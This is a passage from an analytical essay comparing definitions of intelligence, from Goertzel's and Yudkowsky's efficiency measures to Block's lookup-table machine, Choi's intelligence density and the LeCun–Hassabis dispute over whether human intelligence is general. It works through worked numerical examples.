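Unlike Legg and Hutter's agents, which have to work out what earns reward, Goertzel's agent receives the goal as an extra input. His weights, $\nu$ and $\gamma$, don't have to favour simplicity, because he wants to describe the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with specialisation in particular environments and goals. The score therefore depends on the choice of weights, and two people who chose differently could rank the same agents differently without either making a mistake.

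The second definition, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides each reward by the resources used to earn it:

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \frac{\nu(\mu)\;\gamma(g,\mu)\;\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\;\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\;V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

where $\eta(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses $Q$ units of resources. "For simplicity" Goertzel merges time, memory, energy and the rest into the single number $Q$.

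Suppose a careful agent scores 0.9 on every goal using 10 units of resources, and a hasty one scores 0.1 using 1 unit. With weights that add up to 1, the first definition gives the careful agent 0.9 and the hasty one 0.1. The second definition divides these scores by the resources used, which puts the hasty agent ahead, 0.1 to 0.09.

Environments that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does don't affect rankings by universal intelligence, but they do affect rankings when results are divided by resources. In such an environment, an agent that uses 1 unit of resources scores a thousand times as high as one that uses 1,000 units trying to understand the environment. The more of these environments there are, the more the measure favours agents that don't think.

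Goertzel measures *intellectual breadth* separately. He treats an agent's success in each context as a share of its total success and calculates how evenly those shares are spread. An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of zero bits, and one that does equally well in 1,024 equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 10 bits. An agent that does equally badly in all 1,024 also has 10 bits, so breadth has to be read alongside a measure of success.

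### How a thermostat beats a planner

The hasty agent wins because of a general fault in the ratio, which can favour a system that achieves little with very few resources. Suppose a thermostat gains 1 bit with one operation, and a planner that organises a city's ambulances gains 40 bits with a billion operations. The thermostat scores 1 bit per operation and the planner 0.00000004, so by this measure the thermostat is 25 million times as intelligent.

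Averaging over domains would lower the thermostat's score, because it works in only one, but not by enough to put a planner ahead. If there are a thousand domains and the thermostat scores nothing in 999 of them, its average is still 0.001 bits per operation. A planner that gained 40 bits in every domain, using the same number of operations each time, would still score 25,000 times lower. A definition could require some minimum breadth before applying the ratio, but the simplest device that met the minimum would probably then rank first.

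The trouble is that bits are logarithms and resources aren't. The best of $N$ random tries is typically somewhere around the top $1/N$ of outcomes, which is worth roughly $\log_2 N$ bits. The same blind method therefore gets these scores, depending on when it stops:

| Random tries | Bits gained (roughly) | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.00002 |

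The searcher is just as clever in the last row as in the first, but the ratio falls by a factor of about 26,000.

The ratio also gives the wrong result for the gift. Suppose that Muehlhauser could gain 10 bits by spending a thousand dollars and 30 bits by spending ten billion. His score would be 0.01 bits per dollar before the gift and 0.000000003 after he spent it. The definition therefore implies that he is now about three million times less intelligent, when it was supposed to show that the money hadn't made him more intelligent.

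### Budgets and curves

Yudkowsky soon conceded most of this. In his follow-up, he admits that dividing by total resources is "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources rather than a usable formula. He says he really wanted to rank systems by their performance with the same resources, and that he might have to accept that some pairs of systems can't be ranked.

A fixed budget removes the thermostat's advantage if the budget is large enough. Given a billion operations, the thermostat still gains 1 bit and the planner gains 40. But the choice of budget then matters a great deal. Suppose that a dispatcher's rule of thumb, "send the nearest free ambulance", competes with both:

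| Operations allowed | Thermostat | Rule of thumb | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 12 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 bit | 12 bits | 40 bits |

Each of the three is best with a different budget, so their ranking depends on which budget is used. Legg and Veness's test had the same problem, since MC-AIXI came first on long trials but not on short ones.

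Hanson proposed keeping the whole table for a mind, just as economists describe a factory with a *production function*, which gives its output for each combination of inputs. The table would show how much another unit of computation adds at each point. Yudkowsky asked whether dividing extra output by extra resources was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources. It is at least more informative, because it shows that the rule of thumb gains nothing from a larger budget while the planner gains 40 bits, and being able to use more resources is arguably part of being intelligent. But this gives each mind a curve rather than a single score. If two curves cross, ranking the minds requires weights for the budgets, just as ranking them across goals requires weights for the goals.

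Goertzel mentions the alternative of keeping several resources separate, so that one agent beats another only if it does at least as well on results, time, memory and energy, and better on at least one of them. The clever rat then beats a person, since it achieves as much with a smaller brain. That is acceptable if "beats" means "is the better design", but Legg and Hutter would rightly deny that it means "is more intelligent". The rule avoids absurd rankings by leaving unranked most of the minds that people want to compare. For example, it doesn't rank an ordinary rat against a person, because the person achieves more and the rat uses less, and it doesn't rank the thermostat against the planner either.

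### Who sets the prices?

Combining different resources into a single denominator requires prices for them. Suppose that two programs get equally good results, the first with 100 seconds of processing and 1 gigabyte of memory, the second with 10 seconds and 10 gigabytes. The first is more efficient if a gigabyte costs more than ten seconds of processing, and the second is more efficient if it costs less. If the market set the prices, a fall in the price of memory could make the second program the more intelligent one, even though neither program had changed.

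Yudkowsky thinks market prices don't solve the problem of valuing resources, because somebody still has to value them and may do it stupidly. Prices can't help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, since they are part of what is being measured. An agent's own valuations are no better. If a mind would trade one unit of memory for two units of processing power, an observer can't easily tell whether memory is worth twice as much or whether the mind uses its processing power badly. Some resources don't come in units. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it is hard to say how much she has used, especially as she still has the memories afterwards.

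Goals also affect what counts as a resource. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up defined a resource as something useful for more than one goal that, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. A mountaineer's oxygen is a resource because she needs it for both the climb and the descent. An agent with one final goal and no use for anything it might save has no reason to economise. Calling it wasteful means that somebody else could have used what it spent. The owner of the electricity it uses could reasonably make that complaint, but the denominator would then depend on someone's preferences, as the numerator does.

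### Natural selection

Natural selection is a good test of the definition because it is clearly cross-domain, having produced wings, eyes, immune systems and the instincts of bees and beavers, yet has no goal in mind. Optimization power requires only an order of preference, which an observer can supply by ranking outcomes by how many descendants they leave. This ranking can help predict results. For example, when doctors introduce a new antibiotic, biologists can predict that bacteria will become resistant to it without knowing which mutations will be responsible. Yudkowsky considers it worthwhile to describe a system as an optimizer when people can predict the result better than the steps.

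Natural selection does badly on efficiency. Yudkowsky puts its resources at 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments, and says that human engineers with the same resources would make far better products. He says he had to take resources into account because natural selection might otherwise look as intelligent as people. This reason is legitimate by Carnap's test, since a definition that rated natural selection as highly as engineers would be far from the everyday concept of intelligence. But his comparison at equal resources is a guess, because nobody can test it.

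The engineers also start with brains that natural selection took those 3.85 billion years to produce, an advantage the comparison leaves out. If we count the resources used to make an agent, the engineers' total is at least as large as natural selection's. If we don't, a machine that merely looks up answers that others have worked out in advance is extremely efficient. Most people would want to count some of the preparation but not all of it, and the definition doesn't specify how much.

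Natural selection is very slow compared with an engineer, but it is much faster than blind search. About $10^{44}$ random tries could be expected to find a target of roughly 146 bits. Suppose that a bacterium can't live unless 1,000 places in its DNA each have the right one of the four chemical letters. Specifying those letters takes 2,000 bits, so a blind search would need about $10^{602}$ tries to find them. Natural selection needed $10^{44}$ or fewer because it keeps partial successes and builds on them. In this example, it is faster than blind search by a factor with more than 500 digits.

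### Amoebas and flatworms

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn this kind of comparison into a measure of biological intelligence. (Michael Levin is a biologist, and not the Leonid Levin who devised universal search.) Their *search efficiency* is

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is what an organism can expect to spend on reaching a goal and $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is what a random walk would spend. This $K$ is unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. Chance performance scores 0, and each additional point means that the organism is ten times as efficient. The cost can be in seconds or units of energy, and the choice of unit makes no difference because it cancels out.

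Search efficiency corrects the worst fault of the plain ratio by ranking the planner above the thermostat. Suppose a blind searcher needs one operation for each try. It would need about two operations to match the thermostat's 1 bit, so the thermostat's $K$ is 0.3. It would need about a trillion to match the planner's 40 bits, a thousand times what the planner used, so the planner's $K$ is 3. Search efficiency also separates two minds that Yudkowsky describes. One gains 40 bits with a trillion operations and the other gains 80 bits with two trillion, so their ratios are identical, although he suspects the second is better designed. On the same assumption, the first barely beats blind search, with a $K$ of 0.04, while the second has a $K$ of nearly 12.

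Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate $K$ for two organisms. The first is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which finds food by following a chemical signal. At the speed the cells wander without a signal, an amoeba would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to drift ten cell lengths. Following the signal, it takes about 100 seconds, so its $K$ is about 2.2. A different textbook formula for the random walk would halve the time without a signal and lower $K$ by 0.3.

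The second organism is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In a 2019 experiment, biologists kept planarians in barium chloride, which destroyed the heads of about 83 per cent of them within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the chemical. The activity of some 2,700 of their genes had changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance required the right change in only ten of these genes, which gives about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ years. Compared with 37 days, this gives a $K$ of about 21, which they describe as a minimum.

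But the figure depends heavily on the assumption that only the complete set of ten changes helps. If each correct change helped a little by itself, a simple procedure could test all 2,700 genes, keep a change that helped, and repeat this ten times. With 100,000 cells working in parallel, the ten rounds would take less than 13 days, compared with the worm's 37. $K$ would still be 21 by definition, because a procedure that uses partial success isn't blind, but it would no longer be a sign of much intelligence. The experiment doesn't settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

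Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that $K$ is only as good as the blind search chosen for comparison. For a small circuit in the brain, the random walk could be over connection strengths, firing rates or entire sequences of nerve signals, and each choice would change the result by orders of magnitude. They see it as a virtue of $K$ that researchers must state such choices to use it. This helps biologists compare two versions of the same task, but it helps less with comparisons across tasks. Someone who sorts a pack of cards in two minutes has a $K$ of about 66 if the blind search is shuffling the pack once a second until it happens to be in order. That is 45 orders of magnitude above the flatworm, mainly because a pack of cards has so many possible orders.

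### Whose order of preference?

Optimization power and search efficiency both depend on goals. Without an order of preference, all outcomes are equally rare. For example, any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, but none counts as a success unless somebody wants it. Yudkowsky says his measure requires both an order of preference and a way to measure the set of outcomes. Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of a problem includes goal states and an evaluation of each state.

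An observer can try to infer an agent's preferences without being told them. Yudkowsky's condition is that stating what a system wants and how capable it is must give a shorter description of what it does. This rules out frivolous cases. Saying that a mind wanted one exact sequence of 30 coin tosses explains nothing, because the claim takes about 30 bits to state, as many as the sequence itself. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify either, because "it always lands heads" is simpler than any account of what the coin wants. But several goals may fit the same behaviour about equally well. An observer who thinks a thermostat is aiming for exactly 20°C will credit it with more bits of optimization than one who thinks it is merely keeping the room above freezing.

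Optimization power depends on an agent's goals even when each agent is judged by its own preferences, because those preferences determine how many bits are available. Someone who is perfectly content with half of all possible outcomes can achieve at most one bit, however able she is. Someone who wants only to have a particular 30-digit number on a sheet of paper can achieve about 100 bits by writing it down. A person who wants only to sit in the sun scores almost nothing on this measure, though she scored nearly full marks under Sternberg's definition. If a physicist lost interest in metals and wanted only to sit in the sun, her optimization power would fall sharply, even though she would know as much physics as before.

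## The giant lookup table: right answers without intelligence?

Universal intelligence and optimization power measure a system's results, and efficiency measures also count the resources used to get them. None of these measures covers how the system works inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on these inner workings too. He described a machine that would converse as sensibly as a person and yet have "the intelligence of a toaster".

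### A reply for every conversation

In the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges may be gullible, so Block considered a stricter standard, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. English has finitely many words and people can type only so many in an hour, so there are finitely many possible conversations. A large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

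The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. A version that needs less storage uses a tree with one reply for each thing the judge might say. Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead". They often cite it as a knockdown objection to the Turing test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to a short remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956.

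Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what intelligence is. The argument also applies beyond conversation. If a creature's eyes sent its brain pictures made of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures could reach the brain in a given time. Programmers could therefore list a response to each sequence and build a robot that acted like a person in every situation.

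Any definition based on performance alone must count such a machine as intelligent. A table containing everything a physicist would do in the next hour would get the same rewards as she would in that hour, in any environment. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else, but these definitions would also rank a table of brilliant replies above most people.

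### Accept it, look inside or limit its size

One response is to accept that the table is intelligent. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, says that people who trust the test think of intelligence as like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency. This response fits Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because their definition leaves out resource limits. But people sometimes withdraw a judgment of intelligence when they learn how someone got a result. In one of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knows his method would take the games as evidence that he is clever. By Carnap's test of similarity to the everyday concept, this counts against calling the table intelligent.

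Another way to defend behavioural definitions is to find a fault in the table's behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a peer-reviewed reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Two possible faults are that the table contains nothing about events after its completion and that it has no replies once the hour is up. Block answers that Robinson Crusoe could be intelligent without knowing the news. He adds that people run out of replies too, since nobody could converse for five hundred years.

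Block himself adds a condition on internal processing. He says the machine lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he wishes he could say more. The condition doesn't require a mind to work like a human one. If Martians talked and behaved as we do but processed information very differently, Block would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. The condition also doesn't depend on where the table came from. Block says the machine's apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers, but he also holds that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent.

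Block requires sensible replies and adds a condition on the processing that produces them. That condition might appeal to someone who wants a goal-free definition, because it concerns how answers come about and not whether they are good. But under that condition alone, a machine could count as intelligent for producing gibberish in an elaborate way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for a third response, which requires a system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, where the resources needed multiply with each step added to the task. Block points out that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it concedes his main claim. He also thinks it fails. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass a test, some version of the table might do so. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because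 our minds may rely on methods that would explode on longer tasks.

Shieber avoids most of this dilemma by limiting storage instead of resources in general. The size of Block's machine grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but finding the next reply is easy. Shieber therefore demands the capacity to respond sensibly "without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence". People seem to meet this condition, because a longer conversation doesn't require an exponentially larger brain. Shieber denies that the condition is ad hoc, since the table's reliance on memorization is what makes it seem unintelligent.

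### A table too big for the universe

A judge can't see how much a machine stores, but Shieber argues that a short conversation is enough to rule out a table. He generously estimates that the accessible universe could hold $10^{184}$ bits, with one bit in every cube $10^{-35}$ metres across, roughly the smallest scale at which physics allows storage. He rounds this up to $10^{200}$. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a text of 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech) has about $2^{670}$ plausible versions, which is more than $10^{200}$. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, 800 words would be enough to rule out a table.

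This assumes that the table must cover most possible conversations. If the programmers knew the judge's questions beforehand, a few pages of replies would be enough. Shieber therefore imagines a judge who samples conversations at random. If a machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling three quarters of 1,000 random ones would be at most about one in $10^{27}$. Real judges don't sample so evenly, but they can follow up on earlier answers, and the programmers would have to anticipate every follow-up.

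Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the table could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides. But he accepts that no purely logical argument excludes the table. His calculation therefore defends the Turing Test as a test of intelligence, but a definition of intelligence meant to hold in every possible world still has to mention size. He claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument shows that passing the test isn't enough.

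Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reaches the same condition from the theory of computation. He supposes that two people never need to exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of every such exchange would be enormous but finite, so a computer could in principle look up its replies there. Anyone who thinks computers can't pass the test therefore has to argue from the resources they would need, such as time, memory or program length.

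If no program much smaller than the table could pass, a limit on size would exclude every program that passes, not just the table. Aaronson says there is no compelling evidence for this, as anyone who regards the brain as an efficient computer would expect. He adds that even if it were true, there would be little hope of proving it with current mathematics, since nobody can yet prove even that P and NP differ.

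### Independent answers per bit

In a preprint, Choi builds the limit on size into a proposed measure called intelligence density, which divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by $C$, the length of the system's description.

Choi applies this to a Blockhead for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible conversations, and each stored reply takes about 1,300 bits, so the table takes about $10^{403}$ bits. The logarithm of $10^{400}$ is also about 1,300, so the density is about $10^{-400}$.

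| System | Length of description | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|
| Table for all 100-word conversations | about $10^{403}$ bits | about $10^{-400}$ |
| Single logic gate | about 4 bits | 0.25 |
| Circuit that adds two $n$-bit numbers | proportional to $n$ | roughly constant |
| Rules for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers | about 800 bits | about $6.6n/800$ |

The adding circuit needs about twice as many gates to handle numbers twice as long. The logarithm of the number of outputs also doubles, so the density stays the same. (Choi counts pairs of inputs here, although many pairs have the same sum. Counting sums instead would roughly halve the density but leave it constant.)

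The rules for multiplication consist of the single-digit times table, which takes 700 bits, and about 100 bits of instructions for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. The same 800 bits work for numbers of any length, so the density is about 0.008 for one-digit numbers, 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers, and grows without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its independent outputs increase without limit while its description stays fixed. The multiplication rules meet this definition. The addition circuit never makes a mistake, but it doesn't meet the definition because longer numbers require a bigger circuit.

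This excludes the table only if $C$ counts the bits the machine actually stores. Suppose the programmers filled the table by running a simulation of Aunt Bertha. Then "run the simulation on every possible conversation and list the replies" describes the whole table, and it is hardly longer than the simulation itself. The table's Kolmogorov complexity would be modest, and a density based on the shortest description would be about the same for the table as for the simulation. Choi avoids this by multiplying the number of entries by their length. But the density then depends on how the machine is built as well as on what it does, as Block thought a judgment of intelligence should.

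### Is "correct" a goal under another name?

Choi claims that the measure captures the capacity that lets a system achieve goals, "without requiring goals to be specified". The formula leaves out correctness. According to Choi, a system whose density grows without limit but whose outputs are wrong is poorly calibrated, not unintelligent.

This is hard to accept for a program that repeats whatever anyone types. Its rule is much shorter than 800 bits, it works for inputs of any length, and its outputs are as independent of each other as the inputs are. Its density therefore grows without limit, and faster than that of the rules for multiplication. Choi discusses a similar problem, that a source of truly random outputs technically satisfies the criterion, and answers that correctness decides whether a system's capacity is "directed at a domain". But correctness excludes the repeating program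 only after someone has chosen the domain. The program is nearly always wrong if the task is arithmetic, but always right if the task is to repeat its input.

"Correct" is therefore a goal in the sense of a standard that ranks some outcomes above others. An observer has to set this standard, since the multiplication rules have no final goals of their own. In Choi's example, $1 + 1 = 0$ is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in a system whose only numbers are 0 and 1. For conversation, where no such rules determine what is correct, Choi relies on an evaluator's judgment. Comparing systems that cover several domains also requires weighting the domains. Choi adds the logarithms for each domain, which gives a bit of multiplication the same weight as a bit of medical diagnosis.

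The measure can reasonably be called goal-neutral, because it counts the outputs a system *can* produce. A physicist who now wants only to sit in the sun can still answer as many questions about metals as before, so her score stays the same, but her optimization power would fall. Block also defines intelligence as a capacity, so that it covers someone who pretends to be stupid. He notes that describing a capacity means describing the internal conditions under which the system would use it. For the physicist, the condition is that she wants to answer. If a program's code doesn't separate its aims from its skills, it may be unclear which changes would reveal an existing ability and which would add a new one.

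### Compactness and speed

Intelligence density doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. A program could leave out the times table and multiply by repeated addition, which might make it shorter and so raise its density. But multiplying two twelve-digit numbers could then take nearly a trillion additions, or about 30,000 years at one per second. A short program could also play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. It would have a far higher density than Deep Blue, but it wouldn't make its first move in the lifetime of the universe.

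Choi recognizes this trade-off. A child who memorizes that 3 times 4 is 12 stores more but answers sooner, so memorizing lowers density and increases speed. Block's table takes this to the extreme. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum, because the code already contains the results. The tree version only has to follow one branch per sentence. It would reply at once, apart from the time a signal would need to cross such a vast memory.

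| Machine | Does a limit on size exclude it? | Does a limit on time exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block's table | Yes | No |
| Short program that searches all of chess | No | Yes |
| Pocket calculator | No | No |

A definition meant to exclude both the table and the chess program must therefore limit both size and running time. Aaronson calls a program efficient only if its running time, memory use and length are all modest enough for a physical system with about as many neurons and synapses as a brain. Combining size and time into one score requires an exchange rate, as with other resources. In Levin's universal search, one extra bit of program counts the same as a doubling of the running time, because each doubles the search's bound. At that rate, a search of $10^{100}$ steps adds only as much to the score as 332 extra bits, while the table adds about $10^{403}$. Someone waiting for a reply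 would probably want time to count for more.

Neither limit excludes the pocket calculator, which is small and fast. Suppose an eight-digit calculator takes 50,000 bits to describe. It can multiply about $10^{16}$ pairs of numbers, which gives a density of about 0.001. Choi puts the brain at about $10^{14}$ bits, so its density on the same problems is about two billion times lower. The brain would need about two billion separate domains of this size to match the calculator. Choi attributes the brain's low density in any one domain to its breadth, and says what matters is whether density keeps growing.

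By that criterion, the calculator doesn't know multiplication if its eight-digit limit is a fixed part of it, because it can produce only finitely many outputs. A person with a pencil does know it, because Choi treats paper as working space and leaves it out of the description. But someone could also use the calculator to multiply long numbers in pieces, writing down the partial results, which would make the calculator part of a system that knows multiplication. The 800-bit rules also meet the criterion. Ranking a person above them requires counting the other things the person can do, which requires a list of domains.

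## Human beings: general, or specialised without noticing?

The domains people say general intelligence should cover are usually things that humans can do. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study, and warns against treating this one example as a definition. But a definition that denied humans general intelligence would be far from the everyday concept, so anyone who proposes one should give a reason. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, has offered several reasons for denying that human intelligence is general.

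### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. In an earlier talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence".

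Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He found it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

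Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answered in the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence. They take "universal intelligence" to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean adapting to any computable task. They deny that humans can do either. Even if the brain were roughly equivalent to an ideal computer, which they say is far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention would let it handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

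The two men disagree about how wide a range of problems a mind must handle to count as general, not about goals. For LeCun, intelligence is predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, and being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. A planner needs a goal, but on this account it can be almost any goal.

### A million nerve fibres

LeCun supports his view with a count of functions. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose that each fibre is either active or inactive, so that the brain receives a million bits at a time. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as deciding whether there is a face in view, is then a function that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of activity. Two fibres have 4 patterns, which allow $2^4 = 16$ such functions. Three fibres have 8 patterns and 256 functions. A million fibres have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$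 patterns, or about $10^{301{,}030}$, and

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

functions.

For the brain, allow $10^{14}$ connections between neurons and 32 bits to describe each one. That makes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so there are at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different brains of this size, and between them they can compute at most that many of the functions. The share of functions that any such brain could compute, whatever it had learned, is therefore no more than

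$$\frac{2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}}{2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}}$$

The exponent on the top has 16 digits. The exponent on the bottom has 301,030.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite system, not only brains. A brain of $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits is too small to cover all the functions of 52 fibres. A machine with $10^{200}$ bits, more than Shieber thought the accessible universe could hold, would be too small for 665 fibres. Every finite system is almost completely specialised in this sense, so the count gives no reason to call people more specialised than a dog or any AI anyone could build. Nearly all the functions counted are also patternless lists of yeses and noes, like those that dominate the equally weighted average in the no-free-lunch theorems.

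LeCun's argument about scrambled nerve fibres is better. If a device shuffled the signals in the optic nerve in some fixed way, the brain would receive the same information, but he thinks it would never learn to see as well, even if the device had been there since infancy. Unlike a patternless function, this task has a simple solution. A list of each fibre's original position would take about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, and a cheap chip could use it to undo the shuffle. If LeCun is right, human vision depends on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points, which is a real specialisation, though one that suits any creature with an ordinary eye.

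Hassabis's criterion has the opposite fault, since it is too broad. With enough time and memory, an ordinary computer running universal search would find every solution it could check, so under a literal reading of the criterion, the computer is as general as any physicist.

Chess doesn't settle the matter either. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is not "objectively good at chess", because it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. This shows how far people are from the best possible chess, but a general ability doesn't have to be the best at anything, just as decathletes are good all-round athletes even though they lose to specialists in most of their ten events.

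Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is stronger evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Our ancestors didn't need to play chess or design airliners to survive. If those tasks are outside the range, people can adapt beyond it, and if they are inside, the range is so wide that "specialised" is misleading. LeCun could reply that any list of human achievements is biased in our favour, since people don't keep up games that nobody can play. This is a reasonable warning about blind spots, though people have found some of theirs. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats do much better than people. Engineers have built sonar to do a similar job, but it counts as a human ability only if a person's tools are part of the agent.

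### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general" than defend it. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They argue that a useful definition must have a feasible goal, be consistent (if it claims to be about generality, it must cover something truly general), and be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

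One objection to Legg and Hutter's definition is that it is infeasible, because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But tasks don't each need their own supply of energy, since one ability can serve many of them, as arithmetic serves both a shopkeeper and a surveyor. The weights that universal intelligence gives to environments also have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total weight. And a measure can be useful even if no system can achieve the maximum score.

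By the second criterion, no definition based on human abilities or on a selection of tasks counts as general. This is mostly a point about the word "general", which can also describe things with a limited scope, such as a general hospital that treats only humans. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters because it names the aim of a whole field, and people who think humans are general may aim only to imitate humans. That is a sensible worry about research priorities, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory.

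The third criterion matters more. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check whether a system meets this definition, someone would have to test it on a growing list of jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on learning avoid this problem because they come with a natural measure, which is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

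They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They don't expect one system to be best at everything without adapting, and they say the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system designed specifically to predict protein structures, and to evidence that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. But a learner that could turn itself into a specialist in either proteins or laundry would be very close to what Hassabis calls general.

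The proposal doesn't name the tasks that matter. Goldfeder and colleagues added the word "utility" to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, and they admit they haven't defined it. Economic value and social agreement are two candidates, and they call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. The choice does affect the measure, though. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in a day and nursing in a hundred days, and another does the reverse. Which of them adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts.

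Speed of learning also depends on what the learner already knows. A system that already knows double-entry accounts will seem to pick up bookkeeping quickly. Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, allows for prior knowledge, but their measure as stated does not.

### Easy tasks first

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a measure that doesn't need a list of domains. They separate an agent's *capability*, which is how far up the difficulty scale its successes reach on average, from its *generality*, which is how consistently it solves easier tasks before harder ones. A fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. An assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and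 nothing else would therefore be general but not very intelligent.

Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Then

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}}$$

where $\Psi$ is capability and $\Gamma$ is generality. $M$ is larger when the successes come on harder tasks. The square root is called the *spread*, and it is zero only if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond.

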